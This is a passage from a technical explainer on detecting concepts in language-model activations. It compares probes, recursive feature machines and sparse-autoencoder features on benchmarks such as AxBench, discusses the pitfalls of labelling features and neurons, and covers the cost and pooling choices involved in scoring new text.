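The first sum rewards a direction that makes the example text more predictable. The second covers only the tokens outside the top k, here the ones that scored 0 and 1, and pushes their scores towards zero so that the direction picks out only a few tokens. This takes more compute than the methods above because every step runs part of the language model again, while those methods compute each text's activations only once.

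### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) fits a nonlinear classifier and then works out which directions the predictions depend on. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to language models. The classifier's prediction for an activation z is a weighted sum over the training activations xᵢ, in which nearby ones count for more:

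f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ), with K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. L sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and the weights αᵢ are fitted to reproduce the labels.

The algorithm then computes the gradient ∇f at each training example. This is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. It replaces M with an average over the examples,

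M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

and fits the classifier again. Suppose that two examples have gradients (2, 0) and (1, 0). M then has (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so in the next round only the first number counts towards distance. After several rounds, the concept's direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions change most. Here it is (1, 0). For a concept that needs several dimensions, one can keep several eigenvectors.

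A gradient and its negative give the same M, so the eigenvector may point away from the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) fixes the sign by checking whether the scores rise or fall with the labels, and Hazenoot and colleagues do the same.

### Layers, tokens and examples

Whichever method they use, researchers can either choose a layer for each concept on validation data or combine layers. The best layer ranged from 7 to 31 among the four concepts in the Toronto study, so using one layer for a whole library will work badly for some concepts. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a ridge classifier on every layer but the earliest, then trained a logistic regression on the classifiers' scores. The logistic regression has to be trained on scores for examples that the ridge classifiers were not trained on. Otherwise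 it would give too much weight to layers whose classifiers had memorised the labels.

Passages are usually labelled as a whole, although the model produces activations for each token. Wu and colleagues gave every token the label of its passage. In the sentence about Mara and her sister's house, this would make "Mara" a positive example of envy, even though the sentence can't show envy by its first word. One alternative is to train on one activation per passage, either the last token's or the mean or maximum over all tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over each story but left out its first 50 tokens. Hazenoot and colleagues compared the last token, mean and maximum, and found that none was best overall. With the model Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on social topics was 90.3% for the last token, 91.1% for the mean and 92.2% for the maximum. On environmental topics, the last token was narrowly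 the best.

How many examples a concept needs depends on what the direction is for. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, with machine-written stories:

| Stories per side | Median AUROC | Similarity of two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

The ranges cover three models. The similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two classifiers trained on eight stories per side can both work fairly well and still have quite different directions. This matters little for detecting a concept but a lot for comparing the directions of different concepts.

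Text written by people can require more examples. When Hazenoot and colleagues trained a classifier for corporate governance on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 79.5% with 100 labelled sentences, 83.5% with 250, 84.8% with 500 and 87.6% with 1,000, and it was still rising at that point. Answering "no" every time would have scored 75%.

### AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares these methods on two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tests two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from the published labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

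Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions, such as a question about private schools, and working the concept into each answer. The negative examples are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. Each concept's examples cost less than a cent in total.

The test set has roughly 75 passages per concept and, unlike the training set, includes hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini generated these by listing words related to the concept, finding an unrelated meaning of each word, and writing a text that used the word in that sense. For example, a hard negative for mathematical roots could be a passage about the roots of a tree. The prompts required the two meanings to have no overlap, so these negatives share wording with the concept but don't test whether a classifier can distinguish it from concepts with similar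 meanings, such as envy from resentment.

#### Detection

The table gives averages over the four layers. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R).

| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.543 |
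| Prompted language model | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by performance | 0.917 | – | – | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.165 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.105 |

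The differences in AUROC between the top three methods are not statistically significant. Principal component analysis does badly because the largest variation in the activations is often unrelated to the concept. Linear artificial tomography applies the same analysis to differences between random pairs of activations. Two gradient-based methods that are not in the table did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.426 and 0.246.

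Bag of words, a logistic regression on word counts, does almost as well as the best methods because the words in these machine-written passages usually show whether the concept is present. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to include the concept even if the answer became incoherent, which tends to produce conspicuous words. The positive examples come from GPT-4o-mini and the ordinary negatives from Gemma, so a classifier can also improve its score by telling the two models' styles apart. Wu and colleagues included the bag-of-words baseline because it exploits such biases. A high score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would recognise a concept a person expressed indirectly.

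The two SAE rows use the same autoencoders. Since the concepts are feature labels, the obvious way to detect a concept is to use the feature with that label, which gives an average AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature with the highest AUROC on each concept's training examples, the average rose to 0.917. So the autoencoders had features that could detect most of the concepts, but the labels were often on the wrong features.

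To imitate the low base rates of real text, Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which cut the share of positives to about 1%. F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for difference in means and from 0.91 to 0.69 for the logistic probe. It fell much further for word counts, from 0.89 to 0.53, so the advantage of activations is clearer here than in the AUROCs. The prompted model's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.48, perhaps partly because it could only rate passages 0, 1 or 2 and so couldn't rank those with the same rating. On the balanced set, even a classifier that labelled every passage positive would have an F1 of 0.67, so the SAE's 0.74 is poor. These F1 scores are probably too high, since Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, apparently on the test passages.

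Wu and colleagues describe taking the maximum of the token scores in their methods but the mean in their results, so it is unclear how they computed the passage scores. The choice can change the result, as with the sentence about Mara.

#### Steering

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the model's activations while it answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

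Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, at 0.894. Finetuning the model on the positive examples scored between 0.615 and 0.741, depending on the technique. ReFT-r1 came next at 0.543, followed by difference in means at 0.239. The logistic probe scored only 0.098, although it detected concepts as well as any other method. SAE features chosen for detection also steered slightly worse than those chosen by label.

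The short and long texts from earlier show how this can happen. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, 0), which separates the groups perfectly. Adding the difference in means, (2, 2), to the text without envy at (−1, 3) gives (1, 5), which is exactly the activation of the long text with envy. Adding (2, 0), which follows the logistic regression direction, gives (1, 3), which matches neither text with envy. This is because steering has to reproduce the whole difference between the groups, while a detector can work well using only some reliable part of it.

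#### Larger libraries

Wu and colleagues also trained difference in means and ReFT-r1 on about 16,000 concepts per model. They then finetuned a language model to predict a ReFT-r1 direction from a concept's description alone. For concepts left out of this training, the predicted directions had AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 at layer 20 of the two Gemma models, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions trained on examples. Adding a new concept would then take almost no work, at least if it resembles the other 16,000. Steering scores dropped more, from 0.630 with trained directions to 0.466 with predicted ones on the larger model.

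### Tests since AxBench

The Gemma-2 models date from 2024, and several follow-ups have reused them. *Retrieval is Enough* used ten AxBench concepts and the same layer, 31, of the 9-billion-parameter model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also tests Gemma-2-9B, but it disputes the ranking for steering and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. *Position* (2025) accepts that prompting and finetuning steer better than SAEs, and argues for using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has listed in advance.

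Scherbakov and colleagues extended difference in means to other models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, though they didn't rerun AxBench. For each of their 1,036 contrasting pairs, a person wrote one sentence describing the contrast, and two language models wrote 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres, at a cost of about $0.48 per pair. Both stories in a matched pair start from the same setup, so the concept is less mixed up with subject and style than in AxBench. Directions computed from one model's stories separated the other model's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. This rules out the quirks of a single model's writing as the main explanation, but not patterns that both models' writing shares.

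Their directions also steered much better, with average scores of 1.18 to 1.27 on the same 0–2 scale. Some of this improvement may come from having far more examples. But their prompts were also related to the concept being steered. For hardiness versus helplessness, for example, the prompts were about whether people can change their circumstances. AxBench required models to bring concepts such as rental equipment into answers about something else, which is harder to do while staying relevant.

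### Nonlinear classifiers and combined layers

Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether RFMs detect concepts better than linear methods, and whether combining layers helps. At each layer, they trained a classifier on the last token's activation and extracted one or more directions from the classifier. They then trained a final classifier on the scores from all layers. They used seven existing benchmarks covering hallucination, harmfulness, toxicity and untruthfulness.

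The gains from RFMs were mostly small. On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 93.8% using RFMs at both stages and 93.5% using logistic regression at both. The best single layer with logistic regression reached 92.8%, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same answers, got 65.2%. For toxicity, linear regression at both stages gave the best F1 among the activation methods on two of the three models tested.

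Combining layers helped more when the task changed. Beaglehole and colleagues used directions trained on question answering to detect hallucinations in general responses. Logistic regression rose from 71.0% with the best single layer to 81.8% with all layers, and linear regression rose from 78.6% to 84.0%. RFMs gained less, because their best single layer already reached 82.0%.

Beaglehole and colleagues' steering results partly contradict AxBench. When they steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, RFMs did best, and linear and logistic regression both outperformed difference in means. Logistic probes therefore don't always steer poorly. The results may differ because Beaglehole and colleagues added directions at every layer, while AxBench used one layer at a time, or because steering toward a programming language works differently from steering toward a topic that the model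 has to mention.

A later version appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five groups (fears, experts, moods, places and personas), according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find a direction for "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers would train an RFM on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated prompts.

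### Sentences that people wrote and labelled

Hazenoot and colleagues tested RFMs and linear probes on real company reports and news articles. Their concepts were the three parts of ESG, a framework that investors use to assess companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Each concept had 2,000 sentences, with labels from three expert annotators who agreed unanimously on 87% to 92% of them. The researchers used four language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-31B, which came out in 2026. The ranges in this table of accuracies cover the four models:

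| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 67.1% | 59.8% | 73.1% |
| Weighted word counts | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 86.4–93.0% | 80.4–83.6% | 75.6–84.2% |
| RFM, top direction | 89.2–93.6% | 81.8–86.8% | 77.0–84.6% |
| Linear probe | 94.3–95.1% | 91.5–92.2% | 85.9–86.3% |
| Embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
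| Best finetuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The probe used more training data than the RFM for this table, but it still led by an average of 4.3 percentage points when both had the same 1,000 training sentences. The comparison is still uneven because the probe had a trained second stage to combine the layers, while the RFM's score was a plain average over layers rather than the trained combination that Beaglehole and colleagues used. The result shows that a carefully built linear classifier can beat a simple use of RFMs, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from nonlinear methods.

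On the same 500 test sentences, the probe also beat the model's own answer for every model and concept, by 6.1 points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that does not appear in the model's response. But the probe learned from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the model had only a short definition in its prompt. At least part of the gap could arise because the probe learned how these annotators applied the definition in doubtful cases. Giving the prompted model some labelled examples would help separate the two explanations.

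The embedding model is a useful comparison because the researchers trained a logistic regression on its output with the same labels. Its AUROC was slightly higher than the best probe's for social topics and governance, and slightly lower for environmental topics. Its accuracy on governance was low mainly because its threshold produced too many matches. For someone who only wants to sort documents, an embedding model may therefore work as well as a language model's activations.

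Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. One of the RFM's most confident false matches for governance was a sentence about directors' legal duty to disclose conflicts of interest, which the annotators had labelled as not about governance.

These results also depend on a step that is hard to apply to a large library of concepts. Hazenoot and colleagues added a question with a definition to each sentence, such as whether the text discusses governance in the sense of board structures, ethics codes and so on. For governance, probes on the last token scored 82.6% to 83.4% without the question and 85.8% to 87.8% with the best wording. The scores without the question are below the 85.6% for word counts, though the word-count classifier had 1,600 training sentences instead of 1,000. Averaging the activations of all the tokens made the wording matter less. A library of ten thousand concepts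 would need ten thousand such questions for every text, and processing them would undo most of the reduction in computation that makes classifiers attractive.

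## Labelling features that were found without labels

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are labelled only after training, usually by a language model that reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description. The description can fit those passages well and still describe the feature poorly.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from that list:

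z = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c

Each row of W is a direction, so computing one feature's value takes a dot product and a constant, just as with a concept classifier. Negative results become zero, and a feature is active on a token if its value is above zero. The rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of the features' decoder directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant list c. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

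‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the values to zero.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the constants are zero. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with the values 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with the value 5, at a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the highest values.

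SAEs are given many more features than the activation has numbers because of the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which works if only a few concepts are present at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each SAE had 73,728 features, 32 times as many, and between 80 and 320 of them were active on an average token, depending on the setting.

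No term in the training objective refers to a concept. Feature 4,211 is only a row of W and a direction, and it may correspond to something people have a word for, something they have no word for, or nothing coherent.

### Writing and scoring a label

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical labelling procedure on 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
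2. Show them to GPT-4o-mini and ask for a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. Put together 100 test passages, of which 50 activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 are random passages that don't.
4. Give a separate GPT-4o-mini the description and ask it which test passages activate the feature.

The label's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The average for one fully trained SAE was 0.90.

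A label can do well on this test even if it is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "hereby" and its label is "legal language". Most of the activating passages will be legal and few of the random ones will be, so the label will score almost perfectly. Legal passages without "hereby" would expose the mistake, but a random sample contains few of them. An envy classifier trained with tax law as the negative examples has the same problem.

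An older scoring method, simulation, is more demanding. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons (units inside the layers) of GPT-2 XL. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's value on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods. Feldhus and Kopf also note that the score depends on the simulating model. A high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

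In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire added tests that are harder to pass by luck. They studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Switching a neuron off made the model's predictions worse. They then put back values that a judging model had simulated from the neuron's description, and for strong activations this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also had a model write new texts from the descriptions, and these could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that fit the top examples only by chance would be unlikely to produce such texts.

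Their simplest test is less convincing. The judging model used only a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. If errors were equally common on both kinds of passage and 1% of all passages activated the neuron, only about one in six of the passages the judge picked would actually activate it.

### What the strongest examples hide

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000 in a corpus of 10 million tokens. It is then active on 10,000 tokens, and its label is based on the 15 where it is most active. The other 9,985 may have a broader theme or a different one.

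Cammarata's October 2026 Goodfire essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that is weakly active on stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period. It also describes a neuron for Donald Trump that is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people associated with Trump. The obvious labels fit these neurons' strong activations but are too narrow for the weak ones, so counting every activation of the *Titanic* neuron as a match for the ship would produce many false matches.

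Tigges and colleagues also found, more generally, that they could describe stronger activations more precisely. They consider this encouraging for understanding models, because strong activations also have most of the influence on later computation. But someone using features as detectors can infer little about weak activations from a label tested only on strong ones. Sampling passages from the whole range of strengths before writing the label would help, and takes little work.

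The top examples also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English text. A label can therefore score well on new passages from the same corpus but fail on the texts that someone wants to search.

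Larger corpora reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, asks which texts Goodfire's findings are based on and lists kinds of text that deserve separate tests, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Some of these are rare in ordinary web text but important to anyone checking a model for dangerous behaviour.

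### Where labels and features come apart

A unit can have several unrelated triggers. In a well-known case, a neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If most of its top examples were cats, it would get the label "cat faces", and a photograph of a car could then count as a cat. Language models have similar neurons. Tigges and colleagues found one for Colorado that also had a rare "tornado" mode, which the top 15 examples could easily miss. SAEs are supposed to give each trigger its own feature, but training doesn't guarantee this.

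Several features can also share one concept. Suppose one feature is active only on words starting with a capital S and another only on words starting with a small s. If each covers half of the S-words, either one alone has perfect precision but a recall of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. Someone who searched for the label "words starting with S" and stopped at the first hit would miss half the cases. Together, the two features have an F1 of 1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses such gains to detect splitting, where one concept is spread over several features. It adds features to a small classifier one at a time and counts a new one as part of the concept if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

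Feature absorption is harder to notice, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose an SAE has a "starts with S" feature with direction (1, 0), and the activation for the word "short" is (3, 4). If "starts with S" is active with value 3, another feature has to add (0, 4), and the penalty is 7λ. But a "short" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) already includes the first letter and can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of 5λ. The "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

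Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a feature might miss an arbitrary 5% of words that start with S. This can happen whenever one concept implies another. If a feature for pigs has absorbed part of the feature for mammals, a search for mammals will find dogs but miss pigs. The label "mammals" still looks right, because every passage it matches is about a mammal. The usual scoring procedure probably won't reveal the gap, since few of its 50 random passages will mention a pig.

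To find absorption, Karvonen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on words labelled by first letter. They then looked for words that the classifier got right but the SAE's main features for that letter missed, and checked whether another feature supplied at least 40% of the classifier's score. Finding what the unsupervised features missed therefore required labelled examples, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

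The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by training nested groups of features. The smallest group has to rebuild the activation on its own, which encourages general features to stay general. In most other designs, absorption got worse as the number of features grew, so labels for general features could be less reliable in larger SAEs. Such mismatches between labels and features may explain part of the gap on AxBench between SAE features chosen by label and those chosen by performance.

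### Plausible labels for random features

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain, without correcting for chance, that some seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has the same problem, because several popular methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

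Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained versions of the Pythia models, which had random weights. Automatic labelling scored the resulting features about as well as features from trained Pythia models. Even a random model gives each token its own activation, so an SAE can find a feature for "Berlin" and a language model can label it correctly. The label accurately describes the text, but it is not evidence that the model has learned anything about Berlin.

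Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones better. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, and the SAEs on the trained version scored higher on all but one of their measures. They advise caution because they designed most of these measures to compare SAEs on the same model.

#### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In one control, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could move them, but their cosine similarity to those values had to stay at or above 0.8. A third fixed the encoder directions and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The rows below come from different SAE designs and sparsity settings, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

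| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. It is 1 if every reconstruction is perfect and 0 if they are no better than using the average activation each time. The detection test picks the feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts. For the editing test, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

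The detection result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to search an SAE for a concept. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will go with almost any concept by chance, as happened with the salmon. (Random directions are useful for judging the scores of trained classifiers for the same reason.)

The label scores are less damaging than they look. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so a "near random" direction can still be substantially learned. More importantly, a label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder controls train the encoder without restriction. The random encoder is therefore the best control for labels. About 70% of its features scored 0.7 or lower, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training clearly helps, but the other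 30% of the random encoder's features still got labels that pass the test reasonably often.

#### Missing and unstable features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 vectors from a list of 3,200, some used much more often than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the original vectors, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A vector counted as recovered if some feature had a similarity of more than 0.8 to it. Nearly all the recovered vectors were among the most common.

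If real SAEs behave like this, rare concepts are the most likely to have no feature. But the artificial test may exaggerate the problem. It packed 20 vectors at a time into 100 dimensions, while the SAEs for Gemma had at most 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. The artificial vectors also occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text.

With real models, researchers can't check features against a true list, but they can train an SAE again with different random starting weights and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama-3-8B, shared only about 30% of their features. A concept such as envy could therefore have a feature in one run and none in the next. A feature that appears in only one run can still be a good detector,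 but a missing feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

### The return to individual neurons

A language model already contains units, called neurons, that could be labelled without training an SAE. Neurons are intermediate numbers computed by the MLP, a small network in each layer. The MLP multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activation that the layer passes on. Researchers largely gave up on labelling neurons because so many seemed to have unrelated triggers. Cammarata, who started the 2023 OpenAI project described earlier, recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

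Several studies in 2026 reopened the question. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

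Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated triggers often have a common history. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A language model given only examples from the fully trained neuron could easily label them as unrelated.

Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had a single function or one that far outweighed the others.

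#### The neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One of their examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in two prompts on seemingly unrelated topics, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

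The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. It was generated by the system from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described every neuron in this model and came close to human experts on automated measures of quality. Such descriptions are based on the text that activates a neuron, but here the shared word is the one the model is about to write. Cammarata found the same problem with the *Titanic* neuron. Some of its triggers seemed unrelated, but the next word in those places was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

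A unit can have two good labels, one for the texts that activate it and one for its effect on the output. Someone searching documents needs the first kind, so a neuron labelled "John" for its effect on the output would be a bad choice for finding passages that mention people called John.

Neurons also work fairly well as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text based on the neurons' top passages, descriptions and effects. These neurons generally detected such text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

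#### Replies and the case for autoencoders

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed to keep the increase in loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many labels for anyone to read, even if every label is correct.

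The reply also disputes the figure for Goodfire's own model, which sends each token through a few "expert" networks and one shared network. Tigges and colleagues left the shared network intact, counted only the experts' neurons, and found that the model needed 7.8% of them. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. This weakens the claim only a little, because 88% of the active neurons were still unnecessary.

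Neither point is an argument for SAEs. Evidence that favours other units over neurons is also often old or indirect. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* favours principal components over neurons, but it studies AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in early image networks to design flaws that later networks do not have.

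A better argument for SAEs is that concept libraries usually read the activations passed between layers, not the neurons inside the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into those activations but not into the neurons. If this is right, researchers could label neurons as they are, but would still need an SAE or something like it to separate the concepts mixed together in the activations between layers. SAE designs such as Matryoshka also reduce known faults. Even Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

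## Running the classifiers on new text

To score a new text, we run the language model on it once and apply every classifier in the library to the resulting activations. The result depends on the format of the text, which tokens we read, and how we combine the tokens' scores.

### From text to stored scores

1. Put the text in the same format as the training examples and run the model on it.
2. Save each token's activation at the chosen layer. For a text of 200 tokens and Llama-3-8B, this gives a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns.
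3. Remove the component that most activations have in common, if the training procedure removed it too.
4. Multiply the table by the matrix of directions, which has one column per concept, and add each classifier's constant. The result has one row per token and one column per concept.
5. Pool the token scores into one score per passage.
6. Store the passage scores with the token scores and their positions, so that someone can later check which words produced a match.

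The third step matters because activations from unrelated texts can be very similar. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared the activations of 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences. Their average cosine similarity was 0.69 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.99 in Gemma-3-1B. In Gemma, the part of an activation that depends on the text is small compared with the part that all texts share.

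The simplest remedy is to subtract the average activation m of a large set of texts. This changes a concept's score to

(h − m)·w = h·w − m·w

The last term is the same for every text, so the subtraction doesn't change which passages score highest for envy. But it does affect comparisons between concepts, because each has its own m·w. Without the subtraction, "legal language" could outscore "envy" on every text because its direction is closer to the average activation.

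We can also remove directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If u is such a direction and has length one, we replace the classifier's direction w with w − (w·u)u. Suppose that w is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0). The activations (10, 1) and (0, 5) score 6.8 and 4. After the removal, w is (0, 0.8) and they score 0.8 and 4, so their order is reversed. Removing u from the classifiers' directions has the same effect on the scores as removing it from the activations, and we only have to do it once for the whole library.

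### The cost of 33,732 concepts

Suppose that we had a classifier for each of the 33,732 concepts in the library that Madsen and colleagues built, and applied them all to one layer of Llama-3-8B. Each token would need

33,732 × 4,096 ≈ 138 million multiplications

Running the classifiers adds about 1.7% to the eight billion operations the model itself performs. If the classifiers all use layer 21 of 32, we can stop the model there and save about a third of its computation.

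Giving each concept its own best layer takes no extra multiplications, although we have to keep the activations from more layers. Combining layers takes many more multiplications. Hazenoot and colleagues used 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for every concept. Doing the same for a library of this size would take 4.3 billion multiplications per token, more than half as many as running the model itself.

Storage can be a bigger problem than computation. At two bytes per number, the scores for a million tokens take up 67 gigabytes, while the activations they came from take up only 8. So it is often better to store the activations, keep only the highest scores, and recompute the others when needed. Storing the activations also lets us add a concept later without running the model again.

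### How pooling changes the answer

This example uses two invented letters of 200 tokens each. The first is about a garden, but one ten-token sentence is bitterly envious. Each token in that sentence scores 4 for envy, and the other tokens score 0. The second letter is faintly envious throughout, and every token scores 1.

| | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One envious sentence | 4 | 0.2 |
| Faint envy throughout | 1 | 1 |

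The maximum ranks the first letter higher and the mean ranks the second higher. We would use the maximum to find any passage that contains a threat, because a threat matters even if the passage also has 190 harmless tokens. We would use the mean to measure how much of a company's annual report is about the environment.

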